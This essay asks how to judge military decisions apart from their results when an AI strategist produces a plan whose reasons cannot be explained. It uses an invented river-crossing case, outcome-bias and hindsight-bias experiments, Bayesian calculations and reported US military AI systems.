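# Judging military decisions apart from their results when an AI's plan cannot be explained

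## Decisions, outcomes and plans nobody can explain

Bad weather or an unlikely enemy move can make a sound military plan fail or a careless one succeed. Historians, courts and decision analysts (specialists in choosing well under uncertainty) therefore try to judge commanders by what they knew at the time and how they reached their decisions. This method only works if someone can find those things out, which may not be possible when the plan comes from an AI system. The officers who receive the plan may understand every instruction in it but have no way to learn the reasons for them.

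In an invented case, an army corps (several divisions, with some tens of thousands of soldiers) is about to cross a defended river. Its headquarters uses an AI strategist, an AI system that proposes or chooses military action at the level of a campaign or a whole theatre of war, beyond assisting with staff work. The system's plan has the corps hold its reserve for 36 hours before the crossing, but contains no reason that the staff can follow. Officers can think of reasons for waiting (more bridging equipment might arrive) and reasons against it (the enemy might dig in), but they cannot tell which, if any, produced the figure of 36 hours rather than 12 or 60. The commander follows the plan.

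The choice is an ordinary one at the operational level of command, where commanders turn the aims of a war into coordinated battles and movements. Hochfellner (2026) observes in *Operational Art In The Digital Age* that delay at that level may preserve combat power but lose tempo and initiative. Reinforcing one effort may win a local success while another runs out of strength. It is impossible to tell from the order alone whether a 36-hour wait is wise or foolish.

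### Decision, outcome and decision quality

Decision analysts use the word "decision" more narrowly than most people do. GDRC's *A Lexicon of Decision Making* defines it as an allocation of resources, and likens it to writing a cheque and handing it over, because only a new decision can reverse it. Intending to do something does not count as a decision. *Decision quality*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, quotes Ronald Howard, a founder of decision analysis, and Ali Abbas, who give the example of someone who claims to have decided to diet. At the river, the commander could change course after twelve hours and send the reserve forward, but could not recover the lost time.

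On this definition the decision was the commander's. The AI system produced a plan, which became a decision when a person with authority over the reserve kept it where it was. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) goes further and denies that machines can decide or choose at all, holding that they only execute processes. Whether or not that is right, the river case calls for two judgments. The first is whether a 36-hour wait was a good course. The second is whether it was sensible to follow that plan, from that source, given what the commander knew about both. The answers can differ, since a commander who had never seen the system tested might recklessly accept an excellent plan.

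The outcome is what happened after the decision, including the effects of chance and of the enemy's choices. Decision quality is how good the choice was, given the aims, options and information that the decision-maker had at the time. Quality is therefore fixed when the choice is made, though people may learn more about it later. People have a strong habit of judging decisions by their outcomes, one form of which psychologists call outcome bias. The National Academies' *Advancing the Art and Science of Decision-Making* (2026) gives the example of a company that judges its hiring by how well the new employee performs, not by whether it chose thoughtfully or fairly.

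Since good and bad decisions can each meet with good and bad results, there are four combinations. At the river they might look like this:

| | The crossing succeeds | The crossing fails |
|---|---|---|
| Good decision | The corps waits for bridging equipment that it needs, and crosses with few losses. | Waiting was the best option on the evidence, but a freak flood sweeps the bridges away. |
| Bad decision | The wait gives the enemy time to dig in, but the enemy then withdraws because of a crisis elsewhere. | The wait gives the enemy time to dig in, and its guns stop the crossing. |

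Farnam Street, a website on decision-making, suggests that the lower left, where a bad process leads to a good result, is the worst place to be. People there conclude that they deserved their success and see nothing to correct. A headquarters that got across its river by luck would presumably trust the system more at the next river.

Herodotus gives what may be the earliest clear statement of the distinction between a good decision and a good result in *Histories, 7.10*. The passage is a speech set before the Persian invasion of Greece in 480 BC. King Xerxes has proposed the invasion, and his general Mardonius has supported it. The other Persians are afraid to object, but the king's uncle Artabanus does. He tells Xerxes that good counsel is "no less good, though it has been defeated by fortune", while a man who plans badly and is lucky "has lighted on a prize by chance", but his plan was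 still bad.

Artabanus also advises a king to hear opposing opinions, just as people can identify the purer gold only by rubbing it on a touchstone beside other gold, and then to dismiss the assembly and think. He applies his rule to a campaign from which the army had come home. Xerxes' father Darius had marched against the Scythians over a bridge across the Danube, and the Scythians had urged the Ionian Greeks who guarded it to break it up. Histiaeus of Miletus opposed the other Greek rulers and saved the bridge. Artabanus still judges the plan dangerous, because it made the king's whole power depend on one man.

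In a later, less quoted passage of the *Histories*, available in the online collection Perseids, Artabanus has a vision, concludes that the gods have marked Greece for destruction, and reverses his advice. He has no new argument about ships or bridges. He defers to a source he believes knows better, which is roughly the position of the commander at the river. The invasion failed, but by Artabanus's own rule its failure does not prove that his first advice was right.

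### Why a success rate does not measure decision quality

If one result shows little, a long record might seem to solve the problem: count how often a commander, or an AI strategist, succeeds. The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman and the economist Richard Zeckhauser show why counting is not enough. Friedman and Zeckhauser, in *Strategy Is Only Partly an Illusion*, ask the reader to choose between two lotteries. Lottery A pays $10 with a probability of 60 per cent and otherwise nothing. Lottery B pays $100 with a probability of 20 per cent and otherwise nothing. The expected value of each, the average payment over many plays, is the prize multiplied by its probability:

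- Lottery A: 0.6 × $10 = $6
- Lottery B: 0.2 × $100 = $20

Anyone who is not strongly risk-averse should take B, although it succeeds a third as often. Ranking decision-makers by success rate would therefore put them in the wrong order.

A single result can be misleading. Suppose one person plays A, another plays B, and the draws are independent. The person with A, the worse lottery, comes out ahead whenever A pays and B does not, which happens with probability 0.6 × 0.8, or 48 per cent. The person with B comes out ahead only 20 per cent of the time, and in the remaining 32 per cent both get nothing. After ten plays each, the B player has more money with a probability of about 89 per cent, despite having far fewer wins. The total money won shows which choice was better, provided there are enough plays to smooth out the luck.

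Poker players have such a total, and Friedman and Zeckhauser accept that winnings over many hands are a fair measure of skill. Commanders and statesmen do not. Jimmy Carter failed to rescue the American hostages in Iran and succeeded in brokering the Camp David Accords, and there is no agreed scale on which to subtract one from the other. Success rates also reward the wrong behaviour, since a leader can raise his by taking safe bets even when they lose on average. (A bet that gains $1 nineteen times in twenty and loses $100 the other time has a splendid success rate and costs its owner about $4 a play.)

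A vendor's claim that an AI strategist won 60 per cent of its exercises is open to the same objection. It means little unless we know what the system won, what it lost in the other 40 per cent, and what a rival plan would have risked. The qualification about risk also applies here. A player who draws a blank in lottery B only misses out on $100, but a commander may lose the only corps between the enemy and the capital, and may reasonably prefer a smaller, surer gain.

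### Judging the process

The alternative is process evaluation, which means judging a decision by how it was reached, without using its outcome. The judge needs some idea of what a good process contains. *Decision Quality* (Spetzler, Winter and Meyer, 2016), a business handbook, lists six requirements for people to apply before they act. Each can be turned into a question about the river case.

1. An appropriate frame. Is the problem how to cross this river, or how to hold the enemy's attention here while another corps moves?
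2. Creative alternatives. Did the planning cover crossing at once, crossing upstream and not crossing at all?
3. Relevant and reliable information. Which reports on the enemy, the water and the bridging equipment went into the plan, and how old were they?
4. Clear values and trade-offs. How many casualties is a day's delay worth?
5. Sound reasoning. Do the answers so far actually lead to 36 hours?
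6. Commitment to action. Will the corps really wait, and then really cross?

Spetzler told CBS News that the information should also cover uncertainty. He said that team leaders fall short on all six.

The river staff can answer the last question, and part of the third if the headquarters keeps a log of the reports it feeds the system. They can write their own frame and values into the request, though they cannot confirm that either shaped the plan. They cannot see the alternatives or the reasoning. Strategic Decisions Group's *Requirements of Decision Quality* (2016) describes the six requirements as a chain, with the whole decision no better than its weakest link. If that is right, the staff can judge a plan bad from one weak link, but they cannot judge it good while any link is hidden. The chain is a consultant's rule of thumb, however, and a staff that considered only one option may still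 have considered the right one.

Friedman and Zeckhauser doubt that process is a safe guide. Scholars of foreign policy look for "procedural rationality", which means considering several options, leaving room for dissent, and explicitly weighing costs against benefits. President Anwar Sadat of Egypt was known for deciding by instinct, and in 1973 he attacked Israel although most of his advisers thought it foolish to attack a militarily superior opponent. Critics call the war a reckless gamble, while admirers reply that ignoring sensible advice was what made him a transformative leader. Friedman and Zeckhauser also cite a 2019 experimental study by Dhami, Belton and Mandel in which a well-known structured method for intelligence analysts seemed, if anything, to make their estimates slightly less accurate. To settle whether good procedures produce good decisions, someone would have to test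 whether they lead to better results on average, which again requires the missing scale.

So process is a stand-in for decision quality, and an AI strategist with no recognisable process might still plan well. But Sadat's critics could dispute his belief that seizing a small piece of occupied territory would open "psychological space" for negotiation, and people still can. The staff at the river have no comparable explanation of their plan to dispute.

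### Opaque in practice and opaque in principle

Wood and Rebera call an AI system opaque when neither its users nor its developers have a reliable way to see how it gets from a given input to a given output. Opacity comes in degrees and depends partly on who is examining the system.

Some systems are opaque only in practice. A person could in principle understand them, but their users cannot. The users may lack the training, the model may have too many internal connections for anyone to work through, or its makers may retrain it so often that each version is obsolete before reviewers finish examining it. Other systems are opaque in principle, so not even their developers understand them. Wood and Rebera give several possible causes: the mathematics behind the system is unknown, its layers have no meaning that a human can identify, or it rewrites its own program while it runs.

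These definitions concern systems. "Opaque plan" is a narrower term for a plan whose instructions people can read, but whose reasons cannot be recovered or checked by the people who must approve it. An opaque system can still produce a plan that is not opaque. If the road timetable shows that the last bridging company arrives at hour 35, the staff have a good reason for waiting that they can check for themselves, even if they don't know how the system produced the plan.

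Without such a timetable, the kind of opacity matters a good deal. Suppose the system ran 40,000 simulated crossings and stored them all, and a team of specialists could establish in four months why waiting came out ahead. The plan is then opaque in practice. The commander has only hours and must decide without the reasons, but an inquiry after the war could recover them and judge the plan in the traditional way. Now suppose the stored runs show only that the 36-hour option scored highest, and the scores came from a neural network whose inner quantities nobody can interpret. The inquiry would then know no more about the reasons than the staff did, however long it had.

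Wood and Rebera believe that virtually all machine-learning systems trained on large datasets, including language models, are opaque in both ways. The first half of that claim is hard to dispute. The second half uses "in principle" loosely, because one of the causes they give is that the relevant mathematics or natural laws may not "(yet)" be known. That is a limit of present knowledge, which research might remove. The distinction makes no practical difference to a commander who has to cross a river this week, but it might matter to a court reviewing the decision ten years later.

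Putting a human in charge does not by itself solve the problem. In one of Wood and Rebera's examples, a security service uses an opaque system to flag threats, and the system flags an unarmed person. An officer looks at the video, sees no weapon, and nothing worse happens. The safeguard works because the officer can compare the machine's output with a fact. An officer given a plan to wait 36 hours has no footage that could show whether that is the wrong length of time.

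### What military planning systems did by late 2026

The AI strategist in the river case goes beyond what armed forces have announced. No public report up to the end of October 2026 describes an AI system commanding a campaign. According to official accounts, the systems the United States has fielded gather information, find targets and draft options for people to choose from.

The largest test in war so far has been the Maven Smart System, a targeting and command platform. In *Written Statement for the Record*, Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a House subcommittee in May that Maven and a companion data platform had helped US forces strike more than 13,000 targets in Operation Epic Fury, the campaign against Iran, and had cut targeting times "from days into seconds". He presented the tools as aids to human judgment. Stanley is responsible for the programme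 and was speaking at a hearing on its funding and progress. His claims are about the speed and volume of targeting, not the quality of the decisions.

Agent Network, which the Pentagon launched in June 2026, comes closer to planning. According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the network's software agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders within seconds. The department says the network does not select or strike targets autonomously and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* reports that the agents are also meant to recommend courses of action, the candidate plans a military staff compares before the commander picks one.

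On 31 August the Pentagon added ChatGPT Mil, a version of OpenAI's chatbot, to its GenAI.mil portal. The chatbot handles unclassified documents for planning, policy, logistics and administration. Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) reports that officials of both OpenAI and the Pentagon said they did not want models on that portal used for combat.

A human makes the final decision in all these systems, but may not know why the machine ranked one option first. An article in War on the Rocks discusses both Agent Network and a trial at Nellis Air Force Base in which software drafted courses of action. It leaves decisions about risk with the commander, but warns that officers will come to trust polished output that they did not build and cannot easily check. At a hearing in Washington on 16 September, critics also warned that AI targeting may outpace the humans who have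 to authenticate it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

Commanders' own planning figures give the worry some substance. Brigadier General Carpenter, who leads the US Army's multi-domain command in Europe, expects his forces would have to process more than 1,500 potential targets a day in a major war, according to Fakti.bg's *САЩ ще използват AI за насочване при атаки с дронове и ракети*, a Bulgarian report from late October that draws on Business Insider. Software would match sensor data to the commander's aims and limits and propose responses, from a conventional strike to a cyber operation. A person would make the final judgment on each target, at a rate of about one a minute, day and night.

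David Petraeus, the retired general and former CIA director, predicts that by 2030 AI networks could command sensors and weapons on the battlefield with little or no human intervention, as Webtekno's *Eski CIA Başkanından Çarpıcı Öngörü* reports from a podcast. He was talking about groups of machines the size of a platoon or a battalion, which are much smaller than a corps. In the same report, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, insists that humans will always decide whether and when to fire.

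## What one result can show about a decision

The corps at the river will eventually find out whether its crossing worked. Its officers never learned why the AI system chose 36 hours, so they may be tempted to judge that choice by its result. Decision analysts usually tell people to ignore the result when they judge a decision. That advice suits people who can find out what the decision-maker knew, but these officers cannot.

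### Actor information

In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) explain when a result is fair evidence about a decision. They divide what people know about the possible outcomes into three classes. Actor information is what only the decision-maker knew when deciding. Judge information is what only the judge knows when judging, which usually includes how things turned out. Joint information is what both of them know.

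If an inquiry knows everything the decision-maker knew, the result is irrelevant to its verdict on the decision. Suppose a general knew that a crossing had a 70 per cent chance of success and that no other option had more than a 50 per cent chance, and the inquiry knows this too. If the crossing fails, the inquiry learns only that this was one of the three in ten such attempts expected to fail, so it should reach the same verdict as it would have after a success.

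Now suppose that the general crossed at a place that looks hopeless on the map, and the inquiry does not know whether he had a reason. If he got across, the inquiry may fairly think it more likely that he had something to go on, such as a scout's report of a ford. A judge who does not know the decision-maker's odds, as Baron and Hershey put it, may assume that they were higher for an outcome that occurred than for the same outcome had it not occurred. With nothing but the result to go on, it is even reasonable to presume at first that a disaster such as a space-shuttle accident came from a bad decision. Results deserve most weight when the decision-maker knew far more than the judge does, and especially when he has a motive to lie about it. (Clausewitz, too, did not want military critics to disregard success altogether.)

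People can also use a result to make better decisions later. Someone who draws a red card from a deck of unknown composition learns a little about that deck, but they would learn nothing about an ordinary deck because they already know what it contains. A failed crossing might reveal that the enemy's guns reach further than anyone thought. The corps should use that information when planning its next crossing, but it doesn't count against a plan made before anyone could have known it.

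Outcome bias differs from both of these uses because the judge already has the decision-maker's information and still lets the result change the verdict. To prove bias, an experimenter must therefore make sure participants have all the relevant information the decision-maker had, since taking results into account does not by itself prove bias.

### What is hidden at the river

Baron and Hershey wrote about human decision-makers, who can usually be asked what they knew. In the river case, a machine produced the plan and a commander approved it, and the missing information is different for each.

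For the plan, the nearest thing to actor information is whatever in the system's data and calculations produced the figure of 36 hours. A complete log of the reports that went in would turn the data into joint information, but the staff would still lack any odds the system derived from those reports. Officers who could work out the odds from the log would have no use for the result, but the others would have to treat it as a clue, so it would regain some of the weight that decision analysts took away from it.

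The commander can tell an inquiry which tests the system had passed, what warnings he had received and how long he had to decide. By the time the inquiry judges him, it shares most of this information with him, so the result should hardly affect its verdict on him. An inquiry might therefore reasonably count a defeat against the plan without counting it against the commander who followed it.

### How far one victory should change the verdict

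Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how strong a clue the result is. Call a plan sound if it was a good choice on the information that went into it. Suppose that the staff think the plan is as likely to be sound as unsound, and that sound plans for a crossing like this one win 60 per cent of the time and unsound ones 40 per cent. After a victory, the probability that the plan was sound is

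(0.5 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.30 ÷ 0.50 = 60 per cent.

Suppose there are 200 crossings, half with sound plans and half with unsound ones. If 60 of the sound plans and 40 of the unsound ones lead to victory, then 60 of the 100 victories come from sound plans.

A corps with overwhelming force will probably win whatever the plan. If sound plans win 90 per cent of the time and unsound ones 85 per cent, the 200 crossings, split evenly between them, produce 175 victories. Sound plans account for 90 of these, or about 51 per cent.

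| | Sound plans win | Unsound plans win | Belief that the plan was sound, after a victory | The same, after a defeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even fight | 60% | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| Overwhelming force | 90% | 85% | about 51% | 40% |

The staff learn almost nothing from beating a much weaker enemy, but losing to one should lower their opinion of the plan as much as losing an even fight, as the last column shows. With overwhelming force, sound plans fail 10 times in 100 and unsound ones 15 times. In an even fight, the figures are 40 and 60. The ratio is two to three in both cases, and only the ratio determines how much a defeat should change the staff's opinion. Defeats by a much weaker enemy are rare, so a strong army's results will mostly be victories that teach it very little.

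Earlier opinions matter more than any single result. If good test results had already made the staff 90 per cent confident in the plan, a victory in an even fight would raise their confidence only to 93 per cent. Sceptics who started at 10 per cent would rise to about 14 per cent.

This calculation depends on knowing how often sound and unsound plans win. To find out, someone would have to sort past crossings by the quality of their plans, which is hard to judge. The figures of 60 and 40 are invented, and a real staff might disagree about theirs. If the staff believed that planning makes no difference to a crossing, the two figures would be equal, and the result would not change their opinion of the plan.

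How the corps won can be better evidence about its plan than the fact that it won. For example, a late company of engineers might have arrived at hour 35 and built the bridge that saved the attack. If 30 per cent of sound plans win in this way and only 10 per cent of unsound ones do, someone who thought the plan 50 per cent likely to be sound should now think it 75 per cent likely. But officers may choose such details after the event, and a staff that wants to admire its plan will find something in the battle that seems to explain the 36 hours.

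### Paying for results when nobody can see the work

Economists have another argument for judging by results, which applies where nobody can observe conduct. A principal, such as an owner, hires an agent, such as a manager, but cannot see how hard the agent works. A fixed wage gives the agent no reason to make an effort. Pay that depends on results does, but it also exposes the agent to luck, and an agent who dislikes risk will want higher average pay to accept it.

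Bengt Holmström worked out the best compromise in *Moral Hazard and Observability* (1979). The principal should reward a result according to how much more likely it is when the agent works hard than when he does not. Another measurement is worth adding to the contract if combining it with the result gives more information about his effort than the result alone. Even a measurement of luck can help. For example, sales at rival firms show how good the market was, so the principal can allow for that when she judges the manager's own sales.

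The river figures show what this means in money. Imagine a human planner who would rather save himself $1,000 worth of trouble than plan carefully. In the even fight, careful planning adds 20 percentage points to the chance of victory, so a bonus for winning must be at least $5,000 to be worth the trouble. With overwhelming force it adds only five points, and the bonus must be $20,000. The army would then mostly be paying for victories that careless planning would also have won. (The sum leaves out the planner's dislike of risk.)

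Holmström's model supports rewarding results, but not treating them as evidence of effort. The principal has designed the contract so that the agent will work. She can therefore predict that he did, and she learns nothing about his effort from the outcome. She still has to pay him less after a failure, because otherwise the promise of a bonus would have had no effect on him.

Little of this applies to an AI. A trained AI strategist earns no wage, so the prospect of losing pay after a defeat cannot have made it plan more carefully. Developers do something similar to incentive pay during training, when they adjust a system towards plans that scored well. But they can train it on thousands of simulated battles, and one real crossing would add almost nothing.

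The people who supply and use the AI do respond to incentives. A vendor whose fee depends on results has a reason to test its system thoroughly, and a commander whose promotion depends on them has a reason to question the plan. But a vendor paid for winning crossings has no financial reason to limit casualties unless the contract counts those too. Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed this problem, in which people who do several tasks neglect the ones that nobody measures, in 1991.

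Judging commanders in hindsight may also make them too cautious. Inbar Levy, a legal scholar who studies how people judge military decisions, mentions research in which people took fewer risks if they expected others to judge them in hindsight. She told Furze (2019), in *How do you judge tough military decisions?*, that a commander might become afraid to make riskier decisions, some of which would be the right ones.

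Baron and Hershey accept a similar argument about punishment. It is usually hard to establish what someone knew, so the severity of the harm is a clue to how negligent he was. A rule of punishing worse harm more severely may also set a clearer precedent. They treat how well he thought as a separate question, so a court could have good reasons to punish an unlucky decision-maker without believing that he decided badly.

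### Experiments in which the result should not have counted

To test whether people give results too much weight, Baron and Hershey asked 20 students to rate 15 medical decisions. The scale ran from −3, for an inexcusable decision, to 3, for one so clearly correct that the opposite would be inexcusable. In one case, heart pain had forced a 55-year-old man to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 per cent of patients died from it. His physician decided to go ahead. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the man survived and −0.05 when he died. Across all the matched pairs of cases, they rated decisions an average of 0.70 points higher when the result was good.

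Each student saw both versions of a case, and many remembered and repeated their first answer, which probably made the effect look smaller. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case with 692 people online and showed each person only one version. The average rating was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure.

They also expressed the difference as Cohen's d, which divides the gap between two averages by the typical spread of individual answers. Psychologists usually call 0.8 large. The effect was 1.10 when the physician had made the decision and 0.77 when the patient had, compared with 0.53 and 0.21 for the same cases in 1988. The designs differ, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the newer ones are much more precise. FORRT's *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, an entry in an online atlas of replications,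 lists this as the only replication of the original work and classes it as successful.

Some students may have suspected that the physician knew more about this patient than the general death rate, and counted the death against him for that reason. Baron and Hershey had told them that he did not, and they regard such a suspicion as a bias too, unless the judge has good reason to disbelieve what he is told. The suspicion might explain why the result affected ratings of physicians more than ratings of patients, but students also rated decisions higher after a success when the patient had made the decision himself.

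Baron and Hershey's experiment on gambling gives much less reason for that suspicion. They told 40 readers that a fair roulette wheel would settle every bet and that the person choosing had no more relevant information than the readers had. In one case, a man could take $200 or an 80 per cent chance of $300. On a scale from 30 to −30, readers rated his decision to gamble 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. Across four pairs of bets like this one, winning raised the rating by an average of 9.9 points.

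Readers even took into account the result of the option that the man had turned down. When he took the safe $200, they gave him 15.1 if the gamble would have paid nothing and 9.3 if it would have paid $300. So knowing what another choice would have brought does not necessarily make judges fairer.

People often judge a decision by its result without noticing. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students in their first study whether the outcome ought to count, and seven said no. Those seven still gave successful decisions higher ratings on average. Four of the eight thought they had ignored the outcome, but all four had rated the successful decisions higher.

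In the replication, however, most participants said openly that the outcome should count, with an average of more than four on a five-point scale. Only 44 said that it should not, and their ratings also showed a bias, with a d of 0.64, though with so few people the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.1. Many people who judge by results may therefore be following a principle they believe in, and explaining Baron and Hershey's distinction to them might achieve more than warning them about a bias.

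The last of the 1988 experiments is about delegation, and of those experiments it is the most like a headquarters deciding whether to trust its system at the next river. Baron and Hershey asked 111 students to imagine a classmate choosing between two decks of cards. A red card would win $20 each for the student and the classmate. One deck was half red, and nobody knew the proportion in the other. In one version, the classmate drew first from the unknown deck and then from the half-red one.

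When both draws won, 13 students became more willing to let the classmate choose for them again, and one became less willing. When both draws lost, three became more willing and 12 became less willing. Yet the classmate who lost had chosen better, because drawing a black card from the unknown deck was a reason to leave it, while drawing a red one was a reason to stay. The students were more willing to let someone choose for them again when that person had ignored the evidence from the first card.

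### How a known result changes the odds

In the roulette experiment the odds were fixed, so knowing the result could change only how people judged the decision. Investigators in a real inquiry have to estimate the odds, and knowing the result distorts their estimates too. Psychologists call this hindsight bias. Once people know what happened, they believe it was more predictable than it was.

In 1975, Baruch Fischhoff showed that people judge an outcome to have been more likely when they are told it happened. His participants read a short account of an early nineteenth-century war between British forces and the Gurkhas of Nepal, which few of them would have known about. The account was followed by four possible endings: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, and a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. Fischhoff did not tell one group how the war ended, and he told each of the other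 groups that a different ending was the true one. He then asked everyone how likely each ending had been. People who were not told the ending gave the British about one chance in three of winning, while those told that the British had won put the chance at more than half.

In further experiments, as Baron and Hershey describe them, he asked people to set aside their knowledge of the ending and estimate what someone without it would say. These people still gave the reported ending a higher probability than people who really didn't know it. The ending they had read also affected which facts in the story they thought mattered.

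Baron and Hershey thought it likely that hindsight bias leads to unfair verdicts, but nobody had shown this when they wrote their paper. Kneer and Skoczeń, in *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, have since provided much of the evidence from ten experiments with 2,043 participants. Harmful results made people think that harm had been more probable, which led them to see more negligence.

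Hindsight would distort the calculation itself in the river example. Before the crossing, an officer might estimate that sound plans succeed 60 per cent of the time and unsound ones 40 per cent. Once the corps is across, he remembers having been surer that a sound plan would work, and puts their success rate at 80 per cent. Bayes' rule then gives him 67 per cent confidence that the plan was sound, rather than 60, and he will believe he has reasoned correctly. He could avoid this by writing down his estimates before the crossing.

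### Whether experience helps

Unlike studies that used only students and online volunteers, *Outcome Bias and Expertise in Investigations under International Humanitarian Law* (Broude and Levy, 2019) included some participants who might investigate military decisions. One of its hypothetical strikes draws on a 2009 case in which an American jet called in by German forces bombed two stolen fuel trucks near Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed up to 142 people, most of them civilians. The German federal prosecutor cleared the officers who had called in the strike, on the ground that they did not know the civilians were there. The law judges an attack by what a reasonable commander would have decided with the information available at the time.

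Broude and Levy gave all participants the same facts about three strikes, then told some that no civilians had died and others that civilians had. The participants were officers of the Australian Defence Force, students in Melbourne, and Israeli students with and without field combat experience. The outcome affected most of them to some degree, and they tended to call a strike unlawful if civilians had died and lawful if they had not. According to Furze, the officers were less affected than most, but the Israeli students who had been in combat were the least affected.

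Levy concludes that experience matters, and suggests giving military investigators some sense of what it is like in the field, perhaps through virtual reality. The evidence for this is suggestive at best. Furze reports how the groups ranked but not how far apart they were. Broude and Levy could not assign people to combat at random, so those who had fought may have differed in other ways. A group that thought nearly every strike lawful would also show little difference between the two endings.

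Experience did not help airline and private pilots in the same way. In *All's Well That Ends Well?*, Paz Goncalves Martins, Köbrich and colleagues (2023) tested 60 pilots qualified to fly by instruments alone. The pilots read four stories and judged the decisions hypothetical pilots had made about the weather. In one, a crew landed in freezing rain with no report on how well the brakes would grip, and either stopped safely or ran off the end of the runway.

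The pilots rated the decision as better and less risky when it ended well, and thought it more likely that they would have done the same. Dolan (2024), in *Even seasoned pilots fall prey to outcome bias*, reports that the study counted pilots with more than 2,000 hours in command as experts. Both experts and novices were biased, but a sample of 60 is too small to rule out a modest difference between them.

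An earlier experiment by Stephen Walmsley and Andrew Gilbey, described in The Psychologist, had a similar result. Pilots judged a decision to fly much more harshly if the flight ended in a crash, and an expert subgroup did no better than the rest. In the same way, a staff that looked only at the ending would treat a crossing that succeeded by minutes like any other success, although the narrow margin might be the best available evidence that the plan was poor.

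Combat may teach people how uncertain a decision looks to the person making it in a way that flying hours do not. The difference between the studies could also be due to chance or to how participants were chosen. An army would be unwise to rely on experienced officers to correct for a decision's result without testing them first.

### When an algorithm makes the mistake

In all these experiments the decision-maker was human. People may react more harshly to an AI strategist. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked people to bet money on forecasts by either a statistical model or a human, who was sometimes the participant and sometimes a stranger. One task was to predict how well business students would do from their applications. The model was more accurate than the humans but still made mistakes. People who had seen it make forecasts, and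 therefore mistakes, were less willing to bet on it than people who had not, even if they had seen it beat the human.

A person who has watched both forecasters has a short record of each and should prefer the one with the smaller errors. These participants lost confidence in the model faster than in the human when both made similar mistakes, so they were not judging by results alone.

Other experiments show that people do not start out hostile to algorithms. In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found that people often gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Their participants had not usually seen the algorithm fail. Together, the two sets of findings suggest that officers might accept an AI strategist's plans too readily until its first defeat, then abandon it too quickly. By the figures for an even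 fight, one defeat should lower their confidence only from 50 to 40 per cent, which is little reason to switch the system off.

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that participants were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. A commander who is allowed to change 36 hours to 34 in an opaque plan may feel more comfortable with it, but he still knows no more about the reasons for it.

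For *How Humans Judge Machines* (2021), César Hidalgo and colleagues described the same event to different participants, with either a person or a machine as the cause. People tended to judge the humans by their intentions and the machines by the outcome. There is some reason to judge an opaque plan by its outcome. A human planner can explain what he was trying to do, and the explanation may excuse a bad result, but the officers at the river have no such explanation for theirs. Even so, the lack of an explanation does not make a single defeat stronger evidence of a bad decision.

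None of these studies used military planning. Anyone can later check a forecast of student performance against the actual result, and participants could see dozens of these forecasts in an hour. A corps makes few river crossings, and its officers have much more at stake in each one. They might react more strongly than the participants did, or they might blame the enemy and the weather instead of the system.

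### Hiding the result from reviewers

Warning people about outcome bias does not seem to prevent it. In *Pilots 'very likely' to misjudge flying conditions due to irrational decisions*, Gilbey told The Independent that his team had tried several remedies, including explaining the biases to people, with almost no effect. A simpler remedy is to keep the result from reviewers until they have given their verdict. They would see what the staff asked the system, the reports in its log, the plan and whatever the commander knew about the system's record, as they stood when the plan was approved.

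Judging a military decision without knowing its result could remove a large distortion. In *Outcome Bias in Judgements of the Quality of Experimental Designs*, Bradon asked people to assess the designs of scientific experiments, a task that in principle doesn't require knowing the findings. Yet information about the findings influenced their judgments more than any other factor did.

Hiding the result from reviewers would be difficult in a war. Most officers will have heard whether a whole corps got across a river. Reviewers from another country might not have, and an army could disguise the place names, though this would not work for a famous battle. The existence of a review can also reveal the result because, as Baron and Hershey remark, governments do not usually set up commissions of inquiry into policies that turned out well. An army would therefore have to send reviewers successful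 and failed crossings in the same batch.

The choice of documents can also reveal the result. An officer who knows that the bridges were swept away will look for flood warnings, and reviewers who receive four flood warnings and nothing else about the weather will guess what happened. The headquarters should therefore seal the file before the crossing begins.

If the result cannot be hidden from reviewers, weaker measures are available. Sezer and others, in 2016 work cited by Aiyer and colleagues, reduced outcome bias by drawing attention to the decision-maker's intentions before asking for a verdict. This would help with a human general, but an opaque plan has no known intentions. Reviewers could instead read the same file with two different endings and rate the decision under each. Many of Baron and Hershey's students gave equal ratings when they remembered having judged the same case before.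 A reviewer who notices that his two ratings differ at least has to explain why.

Hiding the result also has a drawback that only arises with opaque plans. Reviewers lose nothing by not knowing how the battle ended if they can reconstruct the odds from the file. When they can't, the result is one of the few pieces of evidence about the system's hidden reasons, and without it they may fall back on their own opinion of a 36-hour wait, which might be worse than the system's.

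A two-stage review would keep most of the benefit. Before they are told the result, the reviewers write down how likely they think it is that the plan was sound, and how often they would expect sound and unsound plans to win such a battle. Once they know the result, they apply Bayes' rule to these figures. Suppose they gave the plan a 50 per cent chance of being sound, and expected sound plans to win 60 per cent of the time and unsound plans 40 per cent. If the crossing failed, their confidence that the plan was sound should fall to 40 per cent. To call the plan reckless, they would need evidence other than the defeat.

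## How historians and strategists judge commanders

To call a failed plan reckless, reviewers need evidence other than the defeat, and military historians have an old method for finding it. The Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz described it in *On War*, published after he died in 1831, in a chapter on criticism, by which he meant studying past campaigns to judge and learn from them. The critic first establishes what happened, then traces effects back to their causes. The critic gives praise or blame only in the third step, which is to ask whether the commander's means suited his purpose.

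An inquiry into the river crossing would first find out when the reserve moved and when the enemy dug in. It would then work out whether the 36-hour wait caused the losses, and finally whether waiting was a suitable way to achieve the commander's aim.

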